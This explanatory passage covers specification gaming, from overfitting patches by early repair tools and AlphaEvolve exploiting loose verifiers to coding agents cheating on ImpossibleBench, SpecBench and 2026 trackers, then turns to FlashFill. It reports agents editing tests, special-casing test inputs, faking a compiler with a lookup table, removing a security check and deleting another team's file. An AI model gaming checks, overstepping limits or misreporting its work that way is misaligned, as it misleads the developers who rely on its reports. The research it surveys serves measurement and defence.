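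Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced no patches. The better tests were useful because they made the failure visible, but they did not enable GenProg to find correct repairs. One likely reason is that the correct patch was seldom among the changes GenProg could make. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's search space.

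The score also gave the search little guidance. Most of the defects had only one failing test, so a plausible patch passed just one more test than the faulty program. There were no scores in between to reward partial progress, and the genetic search could easily become random.

Smith and colleagues measured overfitting with held-out tests. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from an introductory C course, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and a tool generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a reference solution. Smith and colleagues used GenProg or RSRepair (under the name TrpAutoRepair) to generate patches with one set, then ran the patched programs on the other.

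The patches often broke behaviour that the first set had not tested. For programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patches were better when the test set covered more of the program, and when the tests came from the instructor rather than being generated. Trimming patches to their smallest form did not help.

The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse. The students had the written requirements, and they could see from the course's grading system how many tests they had passed, but not what the tests were. The comparison shows that held-out failures are common even when the programmer has read a description of the task. It doesn't show that the students were working towards the score, because a student whose program fails a held-out test may have misread the assignment or made a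 mistake.

Later work found similar rates. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) cites a 2018 study by Le and colleagues in which 73 to 81 per cent of patches overfitted on two benchmarks, Codeflaws and the student programs. Such percentages depend on the denominator. GenProg, RSRepair and AE produced no correct patch for 80 to 89 per cent of the defects for which they had a plausible one. Ye and colleagues give 92 to 98 per cent for the same three systems, which matches the share of all attempted defects left without a correct patch.

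### Deleting a single statement

Developers wrote many of these tests to catch human mistakes. A programmer who changes how a help message looks is unlikely to delete the message, so there may be no test for its presence.

Krafczyk and Schmid (2026), in *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, checked how well such tests reject nonsensical repairs. They started with Defects4J, a widely used collection of 835 defects from 17 open-source Java projects, and excluded 180, mostly because the code would not compile in their setup or the tests gave inconsistent results. For each of the other 655, they deleted one statement at a time, from up to 300 that looked suspicious based on the failing tests, and ran the tests after each deletion.

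For 69 defects, a single deletion made every test pass. In 10 of these, the developers' own fix also consisted only of deletions. For the other 59 defects, or 9 per cent, a deletion that is very likely wrong passes the tests. The share of weak test sets could be higher, since Krafczyk and Schmid tried only one kind of careless edit.

One of the 59 comes from a library that prints help for command-line programs. After an option, it prints the name of the option's argument in angle brackets. The faulty version checked only that a name existed, so it also printed brackets for an empty name. The developers changed the condition to exclude empty names. Deleting the code that prints the name also passes the tests, because none of them checks that a non-empty name appears. Krafczyk and Schmid first encountered this "fix" in the output of a search-based repair tool.

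Cases like this can inflate a repair tool's success rate. jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, had patched 49 of 357 defects in an earlier version of the collection, or 13.7 per cent. After Krafczyk and Schmid removed the unsuitable defects and those where a wrong deletion could pass the tests, it had patched 19 of the remaining 239, or 7.9 per cent, and even those patches are only known to pass the tests.

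### New tests need right answers

Automatically adding tests to a weak test suite is difficult because each test needs the right output as well as an input. Software can easily produce thousands of inputs, but supplying the right output for each is harder. Researchers call this difficulty the *oracle problem*.

Test generators usually run the program as it stands and record its output as the expected answer. This works if the program is right and the aim is to notice later changes, but it can produce wrong tests if the program is faulty. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function that should add two numbers but subtracts the second when the first is 10. For the inputs 5 and 5, the generator records 10, which is right. For 10 and 8, it records 2 instead of 18, so a correct repair would fail the new test.

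Yu and colleagues tried to filter out such tests. Their repair tool, Nopol, turns the tests into logical constraints and solves them to get a new condition for an "if" statement, rather than evolving programs. They gave Nopol the generated tests one at a time and dropped any test that left it unable to find a patch. A generated test that requires the bug will often contradict a handwritten test of the correct behavior, though not if the handwritten tests cover too few of the inputs where the program fails.

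Nopol found patches for 42 of the 224 Java bugs in the study. Yu and colleagues judged the patches with generated tests whose answers they had checked against the developers' repaired programs. These tests exposed 26 of the patches as overfitting. Thirteen fixed the fault for only some inputs, and 19 broke something that had worked before (six did both). The researchers read the remaining 16 patches closely and found only two correct.

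Adding generated tests to the repair process reduced the new damage in 16 of the 19 cases. It did much less for incomplete fixes, improving two and making two others worse. Only one of the incorrect patches checked became correct. The tests worked better against new damage because they record the original program's output as the expected answer, which is right wherever the program already worked properly. On inputs that trigger the fault, that output is wrong, and someone who knows the intended result has to correct it.

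Ye and colleagues took the answers from the developers' repaired version instead. Their generated tests caught 274 of 381 patches that earlier researchers had judged to be overfitting, and showed that 10 patches previously judged correct were not. This is a good way to grade repair tools, but it can't guide a repair because it requires an existing correct program.

People disagree about whether a patch is correct even when they have a human fix to compare it with. In one case, three repair systems produced the same patch for a charting library. One research team called it correct, another called it overfitting, and the third could not decide. Independent annotators also called it overfitting. After Ye and colleagues discussed the patch with the second and third teams, they all agreed that it was correct.

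### Language models in the loop

More recent systems, such as FunSearch, keep the evolutionary loop but have a language model write the new versions of the code. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes FunSearch as one of the first systems driven by language models to get results on open mathematical problems. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve whole files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines.

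Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. In most, the goal was to find an object, such as a function or an arrangement of spheres, that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. The model receives some of the better programs so far and advice from the user, then writes variants. A separate piece of code, the *verifier*, runs each variant and scores the object it produces. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most problems and improved on several.

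Unlike GenProg's random edits, the model's proposals can draw on a description of the problem, but the score still determines which programs survive. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because the setup used a finite number of checks to test a condition that must hold everywhere.

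Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. A verifier that estimates the function's average from the same points gets 1, although the true average is 0.

Numerical integration caused this kind of trouble in the first problem they attempted. The task was to find a function f for which the ratio

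min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the verifier estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, it eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411, so a false record was easy to recognise. A repair tool's user has no such limit to compare against, because a perfect test score is also what a correct patch would get.

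Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried this problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed set of intervals. The integral of a step function is a sum of heights times widths, so calculating it cannot miss anything the function does between sample points. They used this restriction on several related problems and improved the known bounds.

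Elsewhere they made the verifier's arithmetic stricter, because a search can exploit the rounding errors in ordinary floating-point numbers. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, they compared a fast floating-point verifier, which they call "leaky", with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a related problem on how densely spheres can fill space, they could not define the verifier without fractions and extra digits of precision.

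A third approach lets the search use an approximate score and requires a proof afterwards. It was used on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. The verifier added up the overlaps between spheres, and rounding often kept the total from reaching exactly zero. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument showed that an exact arrangement existed nearby. In eleven dimensions, this raised the best known lower bound from 592 spheres to 593.

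Some constructions had to work for infinitely many prime numbers, but the verifier could test only finitely many. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote proofs of general formulas for the constructions' size. In one three-dimensional case, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that the Lean proof checker accepted. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

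## Coding agents given both a description and tests

The score was GenProg's only information about what a program was for. A *coding agent* is a language model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps to finish a task. It usually starts with a written description as well as tests. If the description asks for a sorted list and the tests check only that the output is in order, the agent has enough information to rule out the empty list.

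A coding agent given both a description and tests can still end up optimizing for the tests alone, partly because of how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the score often comes from tests because a computer can run them quickly, while judging a program against an English description takes a person or another model. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a hard task, a model solves the problem twice and passes the tests without solving it six times. All eight attempts get full marks, so training rewards the shortcut three times as often as the solution.

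Some evidence suggests that training has this effect. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Thaman on which reinforcement learning raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent. Another experiment, summarised in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026), implanted beliefs in OpenAI's o3 model about what its grader rewards. Over a run of reinforcement learning, o3's behaviour followed the grader increasingly closely.

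The tests also guide the agent more than the description does while it works. The agent runs the tests, reads the failures, edits the code and runs the tests again. A failing test produces an error message, but the agent has to reread the description to notice that the code departs from it.

*Reward hacking* originally meant getting a high reward in ways the designers did not intend. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it for agents as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". This is literal satisfaction of a specification, where the checks are the specification. An overfitting patch also fits this definition, although GenProg had no description to disregard. Many researchers also count tampering with the checks as reward hacking, and some count any forbidden step towards the goal, so published rates of "cheating" often measure different things.

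### When the tests contradict the description

A program that passes its tests may not follow the description, and checking usually takes careful reading. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests so that no program can pass them and also follow the description. It adapts tasks from SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software projects, and LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

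The researchers made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected result, so that a test requiring f(2) to equal 4 might now require 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added the altered one, so that f(2) had to equal both 4 and 5. A language model wrote the alterations. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any task whose altered tests passed with either the project's real fix or the unrepaired code. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks, which they used along with 103 from LiveCodeBench.

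Agents in the main experiments had instructions to prioritize the description over the tests and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore counted as cheating, and the ideal score was zero. The table gives the 2025 results for GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| Altered tasks | Conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict wording | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict wording | 54% |
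| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser wording | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict wording, with an option to flag the task for a human | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict wording | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Looser wording | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict wording | 1% |

Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that treated the test cases differently from other inputs, or interfered with how the tests compared results.

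The loosest wording told agents to follow the specification "and pass all tests". They could not do both on the conflicting tasks, so an agent that chose the tests was not clearly disobeying. But without that phrase, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The strictest wording told agents to stop and explain the problem if a test was inconsistent with the description, and not to shape the code to pass. Under this wording, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per cent. The wording did not significantly affect performance on the unaltered tasks.

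Wording had less effect on SWE-bench, where the agents worked with many files and more tools. It also failed to eliminate cheating in a later study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested increasingly severe warnings with 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest warning, and a warning increased the rate for four models.

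In one variant, agents could submit a short message asking for human intervention, which ended the task at once. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option lowered the cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, but it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Without it, an agent that noticed the contradiction had to continue until it passed or ran out of turns, so some of the original cheating probably came from the lack of an acceptable way to stop.

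Repeated failure explains less of the cheating. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate across models from 33 to 38 per cent. It also raised the pass rate on unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, so removing the feedback would mean fewer legitimate solutions. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and kept performance on the unaltered tasks, though other shortcuts remained.

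An agent that took the description and instructions literally would score zero on ImpossibleBench. The benchmark measures which of two conflicting texts an agent follows, whereas the evolved program that returned an empty list satisfied a single text too literally. These are different faults and may need different remedies. An agent that follows the wrong text needs to be told which one takes priority, but this doesn't help if that text leaves something out.

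Trusting a test over a description can also be reasonable, because tests in a working project record behaviour that someone wanted to preserve, while a bug report may be hasty. In one task, the description asked for a database component to use the new names of two settings, but the altered test required an old name to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and gave backward compatibility as the reason. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Determining whether agents know that a shortcut is unwanted requires other evidence.

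Some tests altered to contradict the description also do not actually contradict it. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) classified 349 SWE-bench tasks altered in the same style and found 51 in which the changed test concerned behaviour the description never specified. One description was about stacking matrices, but the altered test changed an entry in a matrix product from 6 to 8. A program that passes this test gets its arithmetic wrong without contradicting the description. In about 15 per cent of the tasks, therefore, a pass is evidence of bad code but not evidence that the agent chose the test over the description.

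### When the tests leave out the combinations

Tests that agree with the description but cover only part of it are a more common problem than tests deliberately written to contradict it. SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, has 30 tasks with such partial tests, ranging from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

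Each task comes with a description and visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. Held-out tests then combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might separately check that a program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test makes a single query that does all three. The description tells the agent to expect such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

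Δ = s_visible − s_held-out,

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes. A program that passes all the visible tests and 35 per cent of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 percentage points.

Nearly every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores grew with the size of the reference program. It grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code according to the abstract, and by about 27 according to the body, which specifies that this is for the 90th percentile (the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed). The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21), and Zhao and colleagues call code size only a coarse proxy for how many parts have to work together. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

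The most blatant case involved a C compiler. The agent worked inside AIDE, a search procedure that repeatedly prompts it for new versions and builds on those with the best visible test scores. One version was a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results instead of compiling them. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the table because its visible score was higher.

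In that run, the agent wrote a program that could not do what the description asked, and the search then selected it over one that partly could. The agent had read the description, but AIDE compared the versions only by their scores, much as GenProg did. Even if an agent cheats only once in many attempts, a search of this kind is likely to select that attempt.

### Cheating or lack of skill

Zhao and colleagues treat every positive gap as reward hacking. They argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that met the description would pass both sets. Their argument shows that a program with a gap is wrong, but not why. An agent might try to build a complete database and fail at the hard part, getting the features to work together.

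Several of their results support this objection. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, though their visible scores were nearly the same. The researchers inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. A more common fault was "feature isolation", in which an agent writes separate code for each feature and the pieces cannot share information. The database with the 65-point gap had this fault, and Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately hacking.

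They also added tests of combined features to the visible set, which helps to separate the two explanations. If an agent has the skill to combine features and merely lacks a reason to do so, the gap should shrink. On one database task it fell from 35 points to 9, so the narrow tests were the main problem there. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. This suggests that the agents found the combinations hard to build, and skill was probably the limit on many of the tasks other than the database.

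A compiler built under human supervision shows a third cause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in 186,000 lines, and its developers checked it against a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench's compiler task it passed 97.8 per cent of the 46 visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the 299 held-out tests, so

Δ = 97.8 − 83.3 = 14.5 points.

The compiler handled more than 97 per cent of the valid programs that combined features. Almost all the failures were on invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, which a C compiler should reject but this one accepted. Cheating isn't needed to explain this gap. A model that can write a working compiler can presumably write a check for duplicate variables, but the developers' tests contained only valid programs, so they never required one.

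A gap of zero is also ambiguous. Some agents produced compilers that did not work at all, and these had no gap because they failed both sets of tests. The gap is best read as how much the visible score overstates the program's quality. This is useful to a developer who relies on the tests, whatever causes the overstatement, but it does not measure how often agents cheat.

On ImpossibleBench, unlike SpecBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Passing a contradictory test takes some ingenuity, so a weak model that looks dishonest on SpecBench may look honest on ImpossibleBench because it cannot find a shortcut. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on the altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, perhaps because even a shortcut requires the agent to understand the code.

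More time did not reliably close the gap on SpecBench. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues append to the paper, agents tried to speed up small routines for graphics processors. The visible score measured how fast a routine ran by itself, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole model that used it trained. The share of tasks where only the visible score improved rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. The researchers also had the models review their own work for signs of reward hacking whenever the visible score improved. This lowered the rate from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent on the graphics tasks, but on a set of scheduling and packing problems the rate rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

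### Proving a conflict before work starts

Tests that contradict the description can cause harm. In one of Biyani and Dvijotham's examples, the description required an agent to preserve a security measure, but an altered test required its removal. The agent removed it and reported that all the tests passed. Their system, SpecGuard (October 2026), checks for such contradictions before a coding agent starts work.

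SpecGuard uses language models for three jobs:

1. One model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification of the intended behaviour in Lean, the language and proof checker that AlphaProof also used.
2. Another translates the tests into Lean without correcting them.
3. A third connects the two by working out which inputs to the specification correspond to each test.

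Lean then checks whether the specification fails any of the translated tests. If it does, the result is a proof of

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f),

which means that no program f can satisfy both the specification and the tests.

One description required a date function to print years with four digits, with leading zeros where needed. In an altered test, the expected output for year 1 was "001". The generated specification pads every year to four digits, so it returns "0001". Because the specification is itself a program, Lean can prove the mismatch simply by running it and comparing the two values.

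The proof applies only to the Lean versions of the description and tests. If a model mistranslates either, Lean can prove a contradiction that is not in the original task. Biyani and Dvijotham audited 60 of the proofs for altered tasks and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one bad proof, the connecting code did not use the test's requirement and always returned "fail". The task did contain a conflict, so the verdict was correct, but the proof did not support it.

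Four models used SpecGuard on the 349 altered SWE-bench tasks. Claude Fable 5 detected the most conflicts (72.8 per cent), though it detected some by running the specification, without a complete proof. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the most conflicts (51.1 per cent). The table compares SpecGuard with a simpler method, in which GPT-5.6 Sol reads the task five times and the majority answer decides whether it contains a conflict.

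| Result with GPT-5.6 Sol | SpecGuard | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The vote found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms, but SpecGuard seldom clears bad tasks, mainly because it returns "inconclusive" for a third of them. Holding back the inconclusive tasks as well would catch about 92 per cent of the conflicts but delay about 24 per cent of the sound tasks. Unlike the vote, SpecGuard also produces evidence that someone else can check.

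Biyani and Dvijotham then collected 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in GitHub projects. SpecGuard reported nine of them, eight with proofs. It was inconclusive on twelve and wrongly cleared one. The sample is small, but it shows that the method can find conflicts that were not introduced deliberately.

SpecGuard cannot help with tests that merely leave something out. A description that requires sorting does not contradict a test that checks only the order of the output, since a correct sorting program satisfies both. SpecBench's visible tests do not contradict its descriptions either, since the reference programs pass all of them.

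### Cheating rates in late 2026

The most recent broad comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark, one of 17, covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, not only coding ones, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

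In further results from the tracker, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The uncertainty is too large to reliably separate models with similar rates. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its true rate could be close to either GPT-6.2 Astra's or Gemini 4 Neon's.

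Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes both tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Like the bank procedure that makes a deposit and empties another account, the agent achieved the stated result through a change that nobody wanted.

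The UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). It counts as cheating any attempt to reach the goal by an action that is prohibited or outside the task's scope. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs on cybersecurity tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

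Biyani and Dvijotham report a much higher rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 81 per cent, on contradictory SWE-bench tasks. The two figures are compatible because the tasks differ. An agent can often complete a cybersecurity task honestly, but it can pass tests that contradict the description only by violating the description or tampering with the tests. A model that tries hard to pass will therefore cheat much more often on the SWE-bench tasks. Developers who want to know how an agent will behave in their own projects also need to know how often their tests are wrong.

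## Inferring a program from input-output examples

In *programming by example*, the user gives a few inputs with the outputs they should produce, and the synthesizer has to work out the rule. A coding agent can go back to its task description when the tests leave something out, but the synthesizer has only the examples.

Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied Excel help forums and found that users mostly described the text processing they needed by giving examples. One user wanted to pull a number like 865-000-0000 out of long product lines. An expert on the forum first offered a program that took the twelve characters after a closing bracket, but another row had no bracket. The second program looked for the first hyphen and failed on a row with a hyphenated name. The third searched for three characters, a hyphen, three more,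 a hyphen and four more, which satisfied the user. Exchanges like this often took days, and Gulwani designed FlashFill to replace the expert.

A program in FlashFill's language builds its output by joining pieces of text, each either a constant, such as "Mr", or a substring of the input. It can locate the ends of a substring by counting characters or by describing the text around them. For instance, a program can turn "BTR KRNL WK CORN 15Z" into "15Z" by copying everything from the first number to the end. The language also has loops and conditions, but the 2011 version could not do arithmetic or work out the day of the week from a date.

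Pu and colleagues give an example that shows how much one pair of strings leaves open. A user types "Mr Feynman" next to "Richard Feynman" and wants the same done for the rest of the column. Here are three of the programs that fit:

| Program | Pieces | Constant characters | Result for "Stephen Wolfram" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print "Mr Feynman" | 1 | 10 | Mr Feynman |
| Print "Mr", then copy from the space to the end | 2 | 2 | Mr Wolfram |
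| Print "M", then the input's first letter in lower case, then copy from the space to the end | 3 | 1 | Ms Wolfram |

The third program gets its "r" from "Richard". It needs a command for changing a letter's case, which later versions of the language had.

### Storing every program that fits

The *version space* is the set of all programs in the language that are consistent with the examples so far. FlashFill computes the whole set before choosing from it. A plain list would be far too long, so FlashFill stores the set as a graph.

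"Mr Feynman" has ten characters, counting the space, so there are eleven positions before, between and after them. The graph has a link from each position to every later one, 55 in all, and each link stands for the text between its two ends. FlashFill labels the link with every expression that produces that text. The link for "M" has only a constant, because the input contains no capital M. The link for "r" has the constant "r", the input's first letter in lower case, the input's sixth character and many others. A path from the first position to the last, with one expression chosen for each link, is a complete program. There are 2⁹ = 512 paths, since each of the nine gaps between characters either is or is not a boundary between pieces, and a path can stand for many programs because its links can have several expressions.

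The saving comes from storing the pieces separately. Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, describe a user who turns "Roger" into "Mr. Roger". FlashFill finds over 1,000 ways to get the "r" from the input and over 10,000 ways to get "Roger". Any of the first can go with any of the second, which makes more than ten million programs, but the graph needs only about 11,000 labels for them. (It compresses these further by storing the start and end of each substring separately.)

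When the user gives a second example, FlashFill builds a graph for it and intersects it with the first graph, pairing up their links and keeping only the expressions that appear on both links in a pair. If the second example turns "Stephen Wolfram" into "Mr Wolfram", the constant "Mr Feynman" does not appear in the new graph, so the first program is eliminated. The rule "first letter in lower case" gives "s" for "Stephen" instead of the "r" in "Mr", so the third program is eliminated too. The constant "Mr" and the rule "from the space to the end" are in both graphs.

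A less fortunate second example removes only one of the wrong programs:

| Second example | "Mr Feynman" every time | "M" and the first letter |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Wolfram gives Mr Wolfram | removed | removed |
| Robert Oppenheimer gives Mr Oppenheimer | removed | still fits |
| Carl Feynman gives Mr Feynman | still fits | removed |

Sometimes no single chain of pieces fits all the examples, such as when a column mixes dates like 01/21/2001 and 22.02.2002. FlashFill then sorts the examples into groups, finds a program for each group and looks for a condition that distinguishes the groups, such as whether the date contains a slash. It tries to use as few groups as possible, because giving every example its own group would amount to memorising them.

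The same step can catch a user's mistake. In one of Gulwani's examples, the user turned "Otis Daniels" into "Otis, D." and "Mary Leslie" into "Mary, L.", but turned "Kimberly Jones" into the misspelled "Kimberley, J." The misspelled row ended up in a group of its own, and no condition in the language separated it from the others. FlashFill then set that row aside and learned the rule from the other two. It asked whether the user had meant "Kimberly, J.", which served the user better than following the specification literally.

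### Choosing one program

After a single example, all three "Mr Feynman" programs are still in the version space, and FlashFill has to return one. The language already excludes some programs. For example, it has no information about people, so it can't express a general rule that would write "Ms Curie" for "Marie Curie" and "Mr Wolfram" for "Stephen Wolfram". A richer language could cover more tasks, but more of its programs would fit any given example, so users would have to supply more examples.

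The synthesizer can then choose among the remaining programs by preferring short ones. If length is the number of pieces, the shortest program is a constant that prints "Mr Feynman" on every row, so designers penalise constants. Gulwani's hand-set ranking preferred a substring to a constant, because text that appears in both the input and the output is probably not a coincidence. Pu and colleagues trace "Ms Wolfram" to such a penalty in a later system of the same family.

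A simple cost shows how these preferences compete. Let

cost = number of pieces + λ × number of constant characters,

where λ sets the penalty on constants. From the first table, the three programs cost 1 + 10λ, 2 + 2λ and 3 + λ. The intended program is the cheapest if λ is between 1/8 and 1. Below that range the synthesizer prints "Mr Feynman" every time, and above it the synthesizer produces "Ms Wolfram".

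A value such as 1/2 would work here, but Singh and Gulwani describe a task that needs the opposite preference. A user gives the example of "Mark Sipser" becoming "M.Sipser" and wants "Louis Johnson" to become "L.Johnson". The intended program copies the initial, prints a full stop and copies the surname, which scores 3 + λ. A wrong program prints "M." and copies the surname, which scores 2 + 2λ. The intended program gets the lower, preferred score only if λ is above 1, so no value of λ gets both tasks right.

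Singh and Gulwani used a learning algorithm to set the weights, and gave it more features than length and constants. Some of these features describe how long a piece is, whether its neighbours are constants and whether its case changes. The "r" in "Mr. Roger" is a single character between two constants, and one way of copying it changes a capital to a small letter. The "M" in "M.Sipser" is a capital in both the input and the output.

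The dataset contained 175 tasks from Excel's product team and help forums, with five examples each. For training, a program counted as right if it fitted all five examples of a task and wrong if it fitted one but not all. The algorithm adjusted the weights so that, as often as possible, at least one right program scored above every wrong one. The order of the rest didn't matter, because the user sees the results of only one program.

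On tasks kept out of training, the learned ranking needed about 1.5 examples on average, compared with 4.2 for the older ranking by simplicity. In one test on 123 tasks, the learned ranking found a correct program from a single example for 91 of them (74 per cent), while the older ranking found none. The older ranking also failed to learn 72 of the tasks before the examples ran out. These count as needing five examples, so its true average was probably higher than 4.2. The improvement mattered commercially because Microsoft refused to ship FlashFill until it could learn common tasks from one example, according to *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (2017), by Ellis and Gulwani.

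Even with better weights, synthesizers still made mistakes with titles such as "Dr." Ellis and Gulwani gave PROSE, a software library that grew out of FlashFill, the example "Rebecca" to "Dr. Rebecca". It turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver" because its program took the "r" in "Dr." from the first letter of the name. A ranking learned from the structure of programs made the same mistake. Ellis and Gulwani noticed that the faulty program copied the first letter and then copied it again as part of the whole name, which intended programs seldom do. A penalty for copying overlapping text fixed this case. It would not fix "Ms Wolfram", where the program takes a letter from the first name and then copies only the surname, so the copied text does not overlap.

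Ellis and Gulwani also compared programs by their outputs on the rest of the column. One user turned "[CPT-00350" into "[CPT-00350]". The simplest program adds a closing bracket to every row, but a later row, "[CPT-115]", already had one and became "[CPT-115]]". Their system detected that this output had a different form from the others and ranked a program that adds a bracket only where one is missing above the simplest one. On string tasks outside its training set, a ranking that used only program structure chose correctly 57.9 per cent of the time, and one that used only outputs did so 66.5 per cent of the time. Combining these with the record of what each program copied raised the figure to 83.5 per cent. PROSE's own ranking scored 76.4 per cent, although its designers had tuned it by hand on these tasks.

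### Where the examples cannot decide

A ranking adds information that the examples do not contain. Pu and colleagues write such a ranking as a probability:

P(program | examples) ∝ fit × P(program),

where fit is 1 if the program is consistent with the examples and 0 if it is not, and P(program) is the preference the system had before it saw any. If programs p and q both fit, then

P(p | examples) / P(q | examples) = P(p) / P(q).

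A system that starts out favouring p by four to one will still favour it by four to one after a hundred examples on which p and q agree. If they differ only on inputs that the user has not labelled, the examples cannot show which one the user wants. The ranking still picks one, and it may pick well, but its reasons come from its designers or from other people's tasks. (A system can get more out of the same examples if it also models why the user chose them.)

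The number of rivals is unlimited in a rich enough language. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) uses the examples 2 to 4, 3 to 9 and 4 to 16, for which the expected program multiplies the input by itself. If the language also allows subtraction, then

x² + k(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

fits all three examples for every number k. For the input 5 it gives 25 + 6k, so there is a program that fits the examples and returns any output you like. Most people would still answer 25, and a preference for short programs gives the same answer.

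Even two well-chosen examples can fit more than one program. If "Richard Feynman" becomes "Mr Feynman" and "Stephen Wolfram" becomes "Mr Wolfram", the program could be copying everything after the first space or only the last word. More two-word names would not distinguish these programs, because both give the same output for them. For "John von Neumann", the first gives "Mr von Neumann" and the second gives "Mr Neumann".

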